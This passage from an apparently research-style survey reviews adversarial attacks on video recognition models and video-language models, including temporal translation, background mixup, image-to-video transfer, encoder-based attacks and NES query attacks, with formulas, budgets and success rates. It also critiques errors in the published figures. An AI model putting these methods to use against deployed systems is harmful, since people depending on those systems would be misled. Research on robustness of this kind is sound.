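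Wei and colleagues also tested whether the shifts have to be small. With NL-101 as the surrogate, shifting frames to neighbouring positions gave 65.56% in the one-step attack and 43.37% in the ten-step attack. Moving frames to random positions gave 58.06% and 23.25%, and shifting them by about half the clip gave 57.31% and 26.81%. A small shift leaves most of the motion intact, while a random order creates movements that were absent from the surrogate's training data, so the resulting gradients are probably less useful. A separate comparison of weights gives 51.35% for what appears to be the same ten-step attack that scores 43.37% here, and they don't explain the difference.

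### Why more steps did worse

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, ten steps with momentum transferred better than a single step on still images. On video, Wei and colleagues found that one-step attacks transferred much better than iterative ones. They attribute this to overfitting, which the large number of values in a clip makes easier. Averaging over shifted copies of the clip reduces overfitting. With both averaging and momentum, the ten-step attack matched the best one-step attack on Kinetics-400 (63.50% against 63.22%) but was still well behind on UCF-101 (44.80% against 52.48%).

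A simpler cause, the size of the perturbation, may also contribute. The one-step attack changes almost every value by the full 16. The ten-step attack does so only where the gradient keeps its sign for all ten steps. A value that goes up seven times and down three times changes by only 6.4. The one-step perturbation is therefore larger overall, and can be much larger, even when both attacks use the same ε. Momentum makes signs flip less often, so it may help partly by making the perturbation bigger. Comparing the attacks at equal average change per pixel would separate the effect of size from overfitting.

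Temporal translation added little when TPN-101 was the surrogate. The one-step version gained less than one percentage point over plain FGSM against SlowFast-101. Wei and colleagues conclude that TPN-101 is less sensitive to temporal patterns. If shifting the clip only shifts the gradient by the same amount, the 15 gradients are nearly identical once shifted back, and their average is no better than any one of them. This explanation is reasonable, but Wei and colleagues did not compare the gradients directly, and a later re-run of the attack gave a different result for TPN-101.

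### How much the numbers can support

If an attack succeeds on a share p of n clips, the 95% interval for the true rate is roughly p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). For one surrogate and one target near 50% success, this is

- with 101 clips: 1.96 × √(0.25/101) = 0.098, or about ±10 points;
- with 400 clips: 1.96 × √(0.25/400) = 0.049, or about ±5 points.

A target fooled on 45% of the UCF-101 clips may be as vulnerable as one fooled on 55%. Averaging over several model pairs improves precision, but by less than the number of pairs suggests, because every pair uses the same clips. If the sample happens to contain many easy clips, all the rates go up together. The gain of 22.9 points over momentum is far too large for sampling error to explain, but sampling error could easily explain the 0.28-point difference between the two best attacks on Kinetics-400.

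The interval reflects only the random sampling of clips, not how the result would change with other models, and the six models here have a lot in common. All have ResNet backbones, and each was trained on the same classes as the model used to attack it. The Kinetics-400 models come from one public collection, according to the code for *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*. An attacker who knows nothing about the target could not count on having a model so similar to it.

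Using only clips that every model classifies correctly keeps ordinary mistakes out of the count, but it also removes clips that at least one model misclassifies, which are probably easier to attack. The measured success rate may therefore be lower than the rate for all clips that a given target classifies correctly. However, success is easier here than against a system that classifies whole videos, because the test scores single clips and the target receives exactly the frames that the attacker perturbed.

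The perturbation budget is also large. An ε of 16 is four times the change that made VGG-19 misclassify the robin, and a perturbation of that size in every frame may be visible. Wei and colleagues note that the perturbation isn't consistent from frame to frame, which a defender could check for.

### Background mixup with temporal consistency

Temporal translation became the usual baseline for later work. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reran it with one step on UCF-101 at the same ε, and reported that its own momentum method raised attack success by more than 15% on average. *VideoPure* (2025), which studies a defence, still used temporal translation as its black-box test.

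*Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition* (Li, Ni and Pang, 2025) presents the most detailed challenge. Its attack relies on the link between actions and places. For example, a model that has seen surfing only on blue water may take blue water as evidence of surfing. The attack mixes faint scenery from another class into the clip, then alters the clip to move the surrogate model's prediction towards that class.

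To prepare, they take one random video from each class, cut out the people and the objects involved in the action, and keep one background frame. They fine-tune the surrogate to recognise these backgrounds as additional classes. A separate network, the Mixer, learns by reinforcement learning which background to add to each frame. Its reward has three parts:

- how far the mixed clip pushes the surrogate's highest wrong-class probability above that of the correct class;
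- the same margin on three other models, with a weight of 0.3;
- how similar the Mixer's background predictions are for neighbouring frames, with a weight of 0.1.

The mixed clip is 80% original and 20% background. The attack then takes ten steps of 1.6, using a loss that favours the background's class and a smaller term that encourages similar gradients in neighbouring frames. After each step, it limits all values to within 16 of the clean clip. For example, if a pixel is 200 in the original and 50 in the background, the mix gives 170, and the limit brings it back to 184. Wherever the two pictures differ by more than 80, mixing in the background is enough to reach the limit.

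Li and colleagues used the same three architectures and backbones as Wei and colleagues, again with the ResNet-101 versions as surrogates, but trained the models themselves. Across the twelve surrogate-target pairs with different architectures, their attack succeeded on an average of 75.7% of Kinetics-400 clips, compared with 62.8% for temporal translation and about 15.5% for plain iterative steps. On UCF-101, it averaged 66.3%, compared with 48.8% for temporal translation. Their summary gives slightly higher UCF-101 figures, 69.31% and 52.47%, which do not match their detailed results.

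The Kinetics-400 results contain a smaller error. With 400 clips, every rate must be a multiple of 0.25%, yet 14.85% appears twice among the figures for the plain attack. The same value appears in the same two places in the UCF-101 results, where it corresponds to 15 clips out of 101, so someone probably copied it from there. The error hardly affects the averages.

The re-run also contradicts Wei and colleagues' earlier finding about TPN-101. With TPN-101 as the surrogate on Kinetics-400, temporal translation raised the success rate by 36 to 56 percentage points over plain iterative steps on the four targets with usable baselines. Li and colleagues trained their own TPN-101, so the insensitivity that Wei and colleagues saw may come from one set of trained weights rather than from the architecture.

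#### Which parts of the attack matter

Li and colleagues removed and added components on UCF-101. The averages below are over the same twelve pairs.

| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | 13.5 |
| With the background-class loss only | 28.5 |
| With the background-class loss and gradient consistency | 45.6 |
| With background mixup only | 49.8 |
| Full attack without gradient consistency | 55.5 |
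| Full attack without the reward for consistent backgrounds | 61.4 |
| Full attack | 66.3 |

Mixup makes the largest difference of any single component. A test with fewer steps supports this. After one step, the average success rate was already 31%, more than twice the plain attack's rate after ten. If the step size was still 1.6, most of that success must come from the scenery that was in the clip before the first gradient step.

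A low-contrast picture of the sea is real but weak evidence of surfing, and models trained on the same videos have learned the same association. The attack therefore differs somewhat from a search for tiny flaws in a model, and it could transfer well even when the gradients of two models have little in common.

A more serious question is whether the second part of the reward uses the same models as the final test. Li and colleagues describe the three other models as black-box target models. If these are the models used in the final test, the Mixer was trained on the targets' confidence scores, which makes the attack a query attack during training. It would then have an advantage over temporal translation, which doesn't use the targets' output. Li and colleagues don't test a version without this part of the reward, so its share of the gain is unknown.

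Tuning is another possible advantage. Of the five weights tested for the gradient-consistency term, the chosen value of 0.1 was best for all twelve pairs. Average success was 66.3% at 0.1, 58.3% at 0.05 and 52.6% at 0.2. An attacker who can't see the target's outputs can't find the best value for that target. However, the same settings also did well on Kinetics-400, so tuning on UCF-101 can't fully explain the results.

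Li and colleagues tested the full attack at different budgets. Its average success rate was 5.4% at ε = 4, 31.2% at ε = 8, 66.3% at ε = 16 and 94.0% at ε = 32. They reject 32 because people easily notice the change, and call 16 a compromise. These results matter for every study that uses ε = 16, because at half that budget even this stronger attack fails on more than two thirds of clips.

It also requires less computation per clip than temporal translation. Li and colleagues put it at 392 billion operations, compared with 3,634 billion for temporal translation and 217 billion for the plain attack. These figures exclude preparation, in which the Mixer trains for 100 epochs and the surrogate for another 20.

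### Do transformers change the picture?

All of the targets so far are convolutional networks. Li and colleagues also used the same convolutional surrogates to attack four video transformers: TimeSformer, VTN (which adds attention across frames to an image network), Motionformer (which follows motion paths through the clip) and Video Swin (which favours local relations). Temporal translation succeeded on 32% to 51% of Kinetics-400 clips, depending on the surrogate-target pair, and background mixup on 58% to 73%. These results suggest that using a transformer instead of a convolutional network gives a defender only modest protection.

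*ReToMe-VA* (2024) reports a very different result for temporal translation against the same four transformers, also using 400 Kinetics-400 clips that all the tested models classified correctly. The table shows some of its success rates in per cent. Slow is the Slow pathway of SlowFast used alone.

| Surrogate | TPN-50 | Slow-101 | VTN | Motionformer | TimeSformer | Video Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
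| Slow-50 | 96.50 | 74.00 | 5.50 | 3.50 | 6.75 | 10.75 |
| TPN-50 | surrogate | 52.50 | 4.75 | 2.25 | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| VTN | 10.50 | 10.00 | surrogate | 64.50 | 83.50 | 14.25 |
| Motionformer | 11.00 | 12.50 | 91.75 | surrogate | 86.50 | 29.50 |
| TimeSformer | 10.25 | 10.00 | 85.25 | 57.25 | surrogate | 16.00 |

Attacks from convolutional surrogates on transformers succeed at most 11% of the time here, whereas Li and colleagues found success rates of at least 32%. Chance can't explain the gap, since the sampling error with 400 clips is about ±3 points at rates near 10%. The surrogates here have ResNet-50 backbones, while Li and colleagues used ResNet-101, and the training and attack settings may also differ. The transfer rate from convolutional video models to transformers is uncertain by a factor of about five until someone runs both versions of the experiment side by side.

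In the table, attacks transfer unevenly between transformers. Attacks made on VTN, Motionformer or TimeSformer fool the other two on 57% to 92% of clips, but fool Video Swin, also a transformer, on only 14% to 30%. Attacks made on Slow-50 also transfer better to TPN-50, which has a different architecture but the same size of backbone, than to Slow-101, a deeper version of Slow-50. This fits the deepfake results of Mamede and colleagues, in which sharing the exact backbone mattered more than belonging to the same broad family.

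*ReToMe-VA* also presents an attack without a fixed limit on the change to each pixel. The attack converts every frame to the internal code of an image generator, Stable Diffusion, and adjusts that code during the last steps of generation to raise the surrogate's loss. A penalty preserves each frame's layout, and merging similar features across frames keeps the changes consistent over time. With Slow-50 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded on 25% to 40% of clips against the four transformers, well above temporal translation in the same test. Against TPN-50, it succeeded on 89.5% of clips, slightly below temporal translation.

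Temporal translation and the diffusion attack are hard to compare fairly, because temporal translation limits how much it changes the pixels, while the diffusion attack can succeed more often at lower picture quality. Increasing the diffusion attack's iterations at each generation step from four to twelve raised its average success from 44.69% to 70.11%, but it also increased the distance between the altered frames and real ones, on a standard measure of image quality, from 18.86 to 33.42. An attacker can choose any point between these, so the comparison depends on that choice.

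*VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader comparison that includes newer models, but only under direct attacks. It reports results for 19 video classifiers on 100 Kinetics-400 clips, with ε = 8 for attacks that use the model's gradients. Average attack success ranged from 49.5% for TAdaFormer, which adapts the way it combines frames, to 76.9% for R(2+1)D, an older convolutional network. UniFormerV2 had the highest clean accuracy, 86.7%, but attacks succeeded on 68.9% of the clips it had classified correctly. Attacks on the older TSM succeeded less often, at 54.9%, although its clean accuracy was only 63.1%.

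Plinskiy and colleagues conclude that how a model combines evidence across frames matters more than whether it is convolutional or a transformer. The sample has 100 clips, and each model classifies only some of them correctly, so the interval around any one rate is at least ±10 points. This is enough to distinguish the models with the highest and lowest rates, but not to rank those in between. They also point out that incompatible implementations have made published robustness figures for video models hard to reproduce, and the conflicting re-runs of temporal translation are an example. Their framework includes the background-mixup attack, but they publish no table of transfer between models, which would be needed to settle how well these attacks transfer to the newest models.

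## Transfer experiments from image models and public pretrained encoders to video systems

In the experiments so far, every surrogate was a video classifier trained on the same classes as its target. An attacker may not have such a model, but anyone can download an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), who had also proposed temporal translation, tested whether an image classifier can serve as the surrogate in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*. Their attack, Image-to-Video, perturbs each frame of a clip separately on an image model and then reassembles the clip.

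### The Image-to-Video attack

The attacker can't simply raise the image model's classification loss, because video frames come without ImageNet labels. The attack therefore works on the features at an intermediate layer. If g(x) stands for those features, the attacker solves the following problem for each frame xᵢ:

minimise cos( g(xᵢ + δᵢ), g(xᵢ) ) over δᵢ, with no entry of δᵢ larger than ε in size.

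The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The layers used here end in an operation that replaces negative values with zero, so the cosine can't fall below 0, and the attack can at most make the features perpendicular.

The attack runs the Adam optimiser for 60 steps. Each perturbation starts at a constant 0.01 on the 0 to 255 scale instead of at zero, because with no perturbation the cosine is at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero and the optimiser cannot update the perturbation.

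Wei and colleagues explain why this should cause errors by considering the last layer before classification. In that layer, the score for a class is the dot product of the features and that class's weights, and the two are usually well aligned when the prediction is correct. Suppose the clean features are (3, 4, 0) and the correct class has weights (0.6, 0.8, 0). The score is 5. If the attack changes the features to (0, 0, 5), which has the same length but is perpendicular to the original, the score drops to 0.

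This argument is about the image model's own prediction, but to fool a video model, the perturbation must also disrupt the video model's features. The actual attack also perturbs a middle layer, because attacks on middle layers transferred better than attacks on early or late ones.

### Do image and video models compute similar features?

To justify transferring attacks from image models to video models, Wei and colleagues averaged each model's features over 400 Kinetics-400 videos and computed the cosine similarity between the two kinds of model. They found the features similar "to a certain extent", and adversarial perturbations hardly changed the result. But they chose the image layers that gave the highest similarity, and even unrelated vectors can have a high cosine if they have no negative entries. For two long vectors with entries spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is about 0.75. Averaging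 over 400 videos also hides whether the features are similar for any particular video.

A more direct test tracked the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features during the attack. As it fell in each of four image models, it also fell in the video model NL-101, with correlations close to 1. However, correlation doesn't measure the size of the change. If the similarity goes from 1 to 0.6 to 0.2 in the image model and from 1 to 0.98 to 0.96 in the video model, the correlation is perfect even though the video features have barely changed, so the success rates are better evidence that the disruption carries over.

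### Results against video classifiers

Wei and colleagues used the same six target designs, clip selection method and perturbation budget (ε = 16) as in their tests of temporal translation. The table gives the average percentage success rate over the six targets, calculated from their results for each target.

| Image surrogate | UCF-101 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.7 | 58.2 |
| SqueezeNet | 38.6 | 54.3 |
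| VGG-16 | 35.8 | 55.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 62.0 | 75.0 |
| All four together | 65.7 | 77.9 |

Wei and colleagues report average attack success rates of 65.68% on UCF-101 and 77.88% on Kinetics-400 using four surrogates together, but ResNet-101 alone is only 3.6 and 2.9 points lower. Adding the other three reduces success against three of the six Kinetics-400 targets, and against TPN-101 on UCF-101 it reduces success from 61.38% to 52.47%. The ensemble therefore mainly helps an attacker who doesn't know which image model to pick.

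ResNet-101 may do well because all six targets have ResNet backbones. Wei and colleagues suggest that the 2D and 3D versions of ResNet-101 compute similar features. But matching depth didn't help on Kinetics-400, where the ResNet-101 surrogate did slightly better against the ResNet-50 version of each target than against the ResNet-101 version.

A later comparison weakens the explanation further. *Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos* (Wang, Guo and Wang, 2023) reran the attack on Kinetics-400 with DenseNet-121, an image network from a different family, and reported 81.69%. Its rerun with ResNet-101 averaged 75.79%. Good transfer evidently doesn't require a shared family, at least for these convolutional targets.

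### Does it help to take time into account?

Because Image-to-Video ignores frame order, a video surrogate might do better. To test this, Wei and colleagues compared perturbations from their four-model image ensemble with ones that older methods made on video models. They refined the video-model perturbations with ILAF, which strengthens a finished perturbation's effect on intermediate features. The image ensemble did much better than the NL-101 and SlowFast-101 surrogates, but TPN-101 did better than the ensemble on Kinetics-400.

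Wei and colleagues suggest that Kinetics-400 contains more motion than UCF-101 and that TPN-101 captures this motion well, whereas an image model can't. This fits poorly with their earlier conclusion that TPN-101 was less sensitive to temporal patterns, and with TimeSformer's nearly equal accuracy on Kinetics-400 with and without attention across time. The motion explanation could still be right, but it needs a test that separates motion from other differences between the surrogates.

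In the rerun by Wang and colleagues, momentum attacks from TPN-101 succeeded on 52.50% of clips before the feature-level ILAF refinement and 81.06% after it. Much of Image-to-Video's advantage over ordinary attacks from video models may therefore come from its feature-based loss rather than from using an image model.

#### Linking the frames

Wang and colleagues made two changes so that each frame's perturbation depends on other frames. The first averages the images of two frames, and also their perturbations, then pushes the features of the perturbed blend away from those of the clean blend, so each gradient depends on both frames. The second adds a small term to the loss that makes the features of neighbouring perturbed frames less alike.

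Together, the changes raised average success on Kinetics-400 from 56.4% to 69.5% with VGG-16, from 75.8% to 79.6% with ResNet-101, and from 78.8% to 82.3% with the four-model ensemble. On UCF-101, success with ResNet-101 rose from 61.2% to 68.8%.

Most of the VGG-16 gain on Kinetics-400 came from blending, which reached 66.0% by itself. The term for neighbouring frames reached 58.8%, and it helped at only one of the three weights tested. Wang and colleagues compared the weights by attack success on the target models, which a real attacker couldn't do. Blending probably reduces overfitting to the surrogate, as random resizing does, because the pairs are chosen at random regardless of frame order. The term for neighbouring frames was more useful with ResNet-101 on UCF-101, where it added about 6 points and blending added about 2.

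Wang and colleagues also claim to beat video surrogates, with 84.00% from DenseNet-121 against 82.63% for the best attack from TPN-101. The two averages may cover different targets, because their rule excludes targets with the surrogate's architecture, which removes both TPN models for TPN-101 but nothing for DenseNet-121. The TPN models were also the easiest targets for image surrogates. Without them, the ResNet-101 average in the rerun of Image-to-Video falls from 75.8% to 68.6%, so the 1.4-point lead is not good evidence that the image surrogate is better.

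#### Teaching an image transformer about video

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability Using Dynamic Cues* (Naseer, Mahmood and colleagues, 2023) adds a small trainable part to a frozen image transformer. The new part takes all the frames of a video as input and produces one vector per frame, called a temporal prompt. The transformer processes these prompts together with the patches of one randomly chosen frame, and a new classifier predicts the action. The attacker trains the new part and the classifier on the target's training data. The attack then raises the loss on the action label and pushes the image features away from their clean values.

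Naseer and colleagues report the target's accuracy after the attack instead of a success rate. They used eight frames per video, ε = 16 and about 1,500 videos from each dataset. In the results below, the target is TimeSformer, the attack is momentum with random resizing, and the surrogate is DINO, an image transformer trained without labels.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack (%) | Attack without prompts (%) | Attack with prompts (%) |
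|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 75.6 | 51.8 | 35.8 |
| Something-Something-V2 | 45.1 | 22.6 | 15.8 |

The fall from 75.6% to 35.8% means the attack caused errors on at least 53% of the videos that TimeSformer had classified correctly. The share is higher if the attack also corrected some mistakes. Without prompts, the same calculation gives 31%.

The prompts added 15 points on Something-Something-V2, by the same measure, and 21 on Kinetics-400. If they worked mainly by disrupting motion, one would expect a larger gain on Something-Something-V2, where motion matters most. But the adapted DINO classified only 17.4% of Something-Something-V2 videos correctly, so its prompts may have captured little of the motion. Even without prompts, the attack caused errors on at least half of the correctly classified Something-Something-V2 videos. Perturbing single frames may cause so many errors because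 a model that depends on motion still has to recognize the moving objects.

The comparison also doesn't isolate motion, because adding the prompts gives the attacker the action labels, the target's training data and a classifier with the target's classes, all of which could help without any information about time. The most accurate surrogate was also not the most useful. CLIP, an image model trained on captioned images, reached 67.3% on Kinetics-400 after adaptation, compared with 57.4% for DINO, but the same attack from CLIP left TimeSformer at 56.7%.

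#### The same pattern on every frame

*FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses motion only to choose a frame. The attacker finds the frame with the most movement in an unrelated video. A pretrained video network then produces a map of the pixels that most strongly support its prediction for that frame. The attacker scales this map and adds it to every frame of the video under attack. The attack requires no queries and no repeated optimisation.

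Tang and colleagues attacked two video networks, C3D and I3D, on three datasets. They used 100 correctly classified videos for each test and reported success rates of 70% to 74%. The best query attack they compared against had similar success rates of 70% to 76% and needed 3,000 to 5,100 queries on average. With 100 videos, the margin of error is about ±9 points, so the differences between the two attacks, and between the datasets, could be due to chance.

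This is a weaker test of transfer than the others. The attacker takes the map from a public video network such as C3D or I3D, which are also the two targets. The main results don't separate maps made on the target's architecture from maps made on the other one. They also don't include a comparison with an unrelated pattern of equal strength, so it's unclear how much the map's content contributes. The change is moderate. The reported peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 29 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 9 on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with 16 for a one-step attack at ε = 16.

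### When the target contains a public encoder

The attacks above use general similarities between networks. Some systems go further and contain the very encoder that the attacker can download. Let E be the matrix of derivatives of the encoder's features with respect to the video, and h the gradient of the target's loss with respect to those features. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker wants is

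g = Eᵀh.

The attacker can compute E exactly if the target keeps the encoder frozen, but has only an approximation if the target's developer has fine-tuned it. In both cases the attacker lacks h, which depends on the target's own classifier. The attacker can do without h by moving the features as far as possible in any direction, hoping that whatever comes after the encoder will fail.

*From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with VideoMAE-Base, a public video encoder, against temporal action detection models, which find the actions in a long video and give each one a class, a start and an end. The score is mAP, with overlap measured in time instead of area. The attacker knows neither the task nor its training data. The budget was ε = 8, half that of most video experiments, and the attack took only four steps. The results on the THUMOS14 dataset, in mAP (%), are as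 follows.

| Target | Encoder | No attack | Plain iterative attack | Full attack with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer | frozen | 50.40 | 7.59 | 0.12 |
| TriDet | frozen | 49.85 | 6.94 | 0.44 |
| DyFaDet | frozen | 49.85 | 8.29 | 0.29 |
| AdaTAD | fine-tuned | 53.17 | 21.08 | 4.07 |

The plain attack, which only increases the distance between clean and perturbed features, removed about 85% of the mAP of the three detectors with frozen encoders. AdaTAD kept about 40% of its mAP, so fine-tuning may give some protection, although AdaTAD also differs from the others in design. It kept less than 8% against the full attack.

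The full attack adds two terms. The first is a contrastive loss, which the attacker increases so that a perturbed frame's features no longer match those of its own clean frame better than those of other frames. The second makes neighbouring perturbed frames less alike, much as Wang and colleagues did. Without momentum, the plain attack left an average mAP of 10.98% across the four detectors. The contrastive term alone lowered this to 4.00%, and both terms together lowered it to 3.32%. The explicitly temporal term, which acts on neighbouring frames, again contributed little, lowering mAP only to 9.90% on its own.

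The choice of method still matters when the encoder is known. Block shuffling and rotation, an attack designed to transfer between image models, left these detectors with an average mAP of 48.98%, almost the same as with no attack. The attack rearranges the image at each step to avoid overfitting to the surrogate. With only four steps and a surrogate that closely matches the target, this probably makes the attack much less effective.

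### Video-language models

A video-language model answers questions about a video in text. A vision encoder turns selected frames into features, a projector converts these features into inputs for a language model, and the language model generates the answer. Developers often build such systems from publicly available components.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, attacked four of these models with BLIP-2, a public model that answers questions about still images. They used ε = 16 and 50 steps. The attack has three aims:

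- move the vision encoder's features away from their clean values, both within frames and averaged over time;
- do the same to the output of BLIP-2's projector, the Q-Former;
- make that output less similar to captions that describe the video correctly.

Another language model writes the captions from the test questions and their answers. For example, it turns the question "What is the man doing?" and the answer "eat" into "The man is eating." This makes the strong assumption that the attacker knows what the user will ask and what the right answer is. That knowledge may not be essential, since attacks using LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl, two surrogates with simpler projectors that can't use the captions, still succeeded on about 47% to 48% of MSVD-QA questions, compared with 57.98% for BLIP-2.

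#### What counts as success

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label changes, but a reworded answer can still be right, so Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer matched the reference. The attack is untargeted, and its success rate is the share of questions answered correctly on the clean video that the model gets wrong on the perturbed one.

This measure can make an attack look successful when it does almost nothing. On MSRVTT-QA, an older attack generated using Chat-UniVi had a success rate of 32.50% against Video-LLaMA, yet that model's accuracy rose slightly, from 31.42% to 32.03%. The success rate counts right answers that become wrong but not wrong answers that become right. If many of a model's answers are uncertain, any small change may flip some of them in each direction, and variation in the model's wording or the judge's decisions could have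 the same effect.

The table compares the success rate for attacks made on BLIP-2 with the net loss of accuracy, which is a useful check. "Accuracy lost" is the fall in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy, calculated from the published figures.

| Target | MSVD-QA success (%) | MSVD-QA accuracy lost (%) | MSRVTT-QA success (%) | MSRVTT-QA accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 48.4 | 43.0 | 47.9 | 28.3 |
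| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 45.5 | 40.1 | 53.8 | 33.7 |
| VideoChat | 63.1 | 56.7 | 62.4 | 51.9 |
| Video-LLaMA | 74.9 | 68.3 | 79.0 | 66.0 |
| Average | 58.0 | 52.0 | 60.8 | 45.0 |

The attack clearly damages all four models, but the success rates overstate the damage, especially on MSRVTT-QA. Huang and colleagues report an average success rate of 58.26% on that dataset in their abstract, while their detailed results average 60.76%.

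Huang and colleagues call these results competitive with white-box attacks. On MSVD-QA, the BLIP-2 attack did better against Video-LLaMA (74.9%) than a white-box attack using Video-LLaMA's gradients (64.1%). An attacker with the target's weights should be able to do at least as well as one without them, so the white-box attack was weaker than it could have been.

#### Frames the attacker can't predict

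Unlike the classifiers in these experiments, a video-language model samples its own frames, and the attacker may not know which ones. If the attacker perturbs 30% of the frames and the model samples eight at random, an average of 2.4 of the eight will be perturbed, and about 6% of the time none will be.

Huang and colleagues cut the video into short segments, as many as 30% of the number of frames. They compute a perturbation for the first frame of each segment and copy it to the segment's other frames. Consecutive frames usually look alike, and a perturbation made for one tends to work on the next. On MSVD-QA, copying raised average success from 32.65% to 57.98%. Two more elaborate methods did less well. Moving the perturbation along with the estimated motion gave 42.69%, and interpolating between segments gave 52.55%.

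Greater coverage does little to help a perturbation that transfers badly. When Huang and colleagues added copying to two attacks made on Video-LLaMA, the average success rates rose by only about 3 points.

#### Does a shared part make the target less unknown?

Attacks built on BLIP-2 transfer best to VideoChat and Video-LLaMA. As originally published, both models use BLIP-2's image encoder and Q-Former. If the tested versions kept these parts, the attacker had the weights of much of the target. In the terms used earlier, that would make this a grey-box attack, even though the attacker never sees the target's answers.

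VideoChat and Video-LLaMA also seem easier to attack in general. On MSVD-QA, attacks from LLaVA succeeded on an average of 53.5% of questions for these two models and 42.3% for the other two targets, a gap of 11 points. Attacks from BLIP-2 averaged 69.0% and 47.0%, a gap of 22 points. Roughly the extra 11 points could come from the parts they share with BLIP-2, although BLIP-2 and LLaVA differ in other ways too. Attacks from BLIP-2 also work on models not built from it, though less often, as the 47.0% average shows.

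Lu and colleagues use a matching public component as the surrogate for each video-language model they attack, such as the image encoder SigLIP for LLaVA-NeXT. At ε = 8, this attack changed 76.06% of LLaVA-NeXT's correct answers on an action recognition task. They also tested perturbations made on SigLIP against two commercial models whose encoders are not public. At ε = 16, the success rate on the same task was 48.8% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% against GPT-5 mini.

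The commercial models may be harder to fool, so the difference doesn't measure the value of knowing the encoder. The tests are also small, with a random sample of 100 videos per task, and only videos that the model first answers correctly count towards the success rate. For one open model, the published percentages fit a total of 32 correct answers, which gives a margin of error of about ±16 points.

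## Query experiments on video recognition models

Each answer from the target model gives very little information compared with the number of values in a clip, so most research on query attacks against video models focuses on reducing the number of queries.

### Estimating a gradient from answers

Suppose the target returns a confidence score, which the attacker turns into a loss L. The attacker picks a direction u, with one entry for every number in the clip, and sends two altered clips. One has a small multiple σ of u added, and the other has it subtracted. Then

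(L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)) / 2σ ≈ g · u = Σ gᵢuᵢ.

This is the directional derivative, the rate at which the loss rises along u. It is a single number, so it doesn't show which entries of u were responsible. Natural evolution strategies (NES) get around this by drawing k random directions, multiplying each by its directional derivative and averaging:

ĝ = (1/k) Σ uⱼ (g · uⱼ), summed over j = 1, …, k.

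NES can estimate the three gradient values used earlier, 0.03, −0.002 and 0.01, from the derivatives along two directions. It normally draws Gaussian entries for each direction, but this example uses 1 and −1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The derivative is 0.042 along (1, −1, 1) and 0.018 along (1, 1, −1). Multiplying each direction by its derivative and averaging the results gives (0.03, −0.012, 0.012). The middle value is six times too large, but a sign step uses only the signs, and all three are correct.

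The method is right on average because entry i of each product contains gᵢuᵢ², which averages gᵢ, plus cross terms from the other entries, which average zero. The example clip has 602,111 cross terms for every entry, and averaging over a few dozen directions leaves most of the noise they add. For a clip of n numbers and k pairs of queries, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(k/(n + k)). For the example clip and 24 pairs, the cosine is 0.0063, so the estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient.

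In the earlier equal-entry example, a surrogate whose signs agreed with the target's on 55% of entries gave a tenth of the white-box gain. To get the same agreement from queries, the attacker would need about 9,500 pairs, or 19,000 queries. The attacker can spread these queries over many steps. If the gradient changes slowly, the errors of many rough steps cancel out, and the total number of queries matters more than how the attacker divides them.

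Searching fewer dimensions saves queries only if the attacker chooses patterns that resemble the gradient more than random ones do. Suppose the attacker allows only combinations of 1,024 fixed random patterns. With 24 pairs, the cosine within that smaller space rises to about 0.15, but the space contains only about 4% of the gradient's length, so the overall cosine is still about 0.006 (0.15 × 0.04). Each method below is based on a different guess about which patterns resemble the gradient more closely.

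### V-BAD: patterns from image models

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, took their patterns from image classifiers. Their attack, V-BAD, which they describe as the first black-box attack on video models, repeats these steps:

1. Run each frame through three public ImageNet classifiers and find the direction that moves their intermediate features towards random noise. In a targeted attack, move them towards the features of a video from the chosen class. Keep only the sign of each entry.
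2. Cut every frame into an 8 by 8 grid of patches.
3. Give each patch one weight, and use NES with 48 queries to estimate how the loss depends on the weights.
4. Multiply each patch's pattern by its estimated weight.
5. Take a sign step with the result, clipped to ε as before.

The example clip would have 1,024 weights, each controlling 588 numbers. Because the step uses only signs, the queries decide whether to follow each patch's pattern or reverse it. (The printed algorithm for targeted attacks leaves out the sign operation.)

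V-BAD needs only the target model's top label and the score for that label. This complicates a targeted attack, because the attacker can't see the chosen class's score until that class ranks first. The attacker therefore starts from a video that the model already assigns to the chosen class and gradually moves it towards the clean video while keeping that label.

Jiang and colleagues attacked I3D, a 3D convolutional network, and CNN+LSTM, which extracts features from frames with an image network and combines them with a recurrent network. They used one correctly classified video per class, ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (12.75 on a scale from 0 to 255) and a limit of 300,000 queries. The table gives the results of targeted attacks. The baseline is an attack that estimates a value for every pixel. HMDB-51 is a dataset of 51 human actions.

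| Target and dataset | V-BAD queries | V-BAD success (%) | Pixel-level queries | Pixel-level success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, UCF-101 | 60,687 | 98.0 | 104,986 | 96.0 |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 34,260 | 96.8 | 62,744 | 96.8 |
| I3D, Kinetics-400 | 54,528 | 100.0 | 84,380 | 97.0 |
| CNN+LSTM, UCF-101 | 84,294 | 93.1 | 159,723 | 60.4 |
| CNN+LSTM, HMDB-51 | 44,944 | 98.0 | 72,697 | 90.2 |
| CNN+LSTM, Kinetics-400 | 70,897 | 97.0 | 117,368 | 85.0 |

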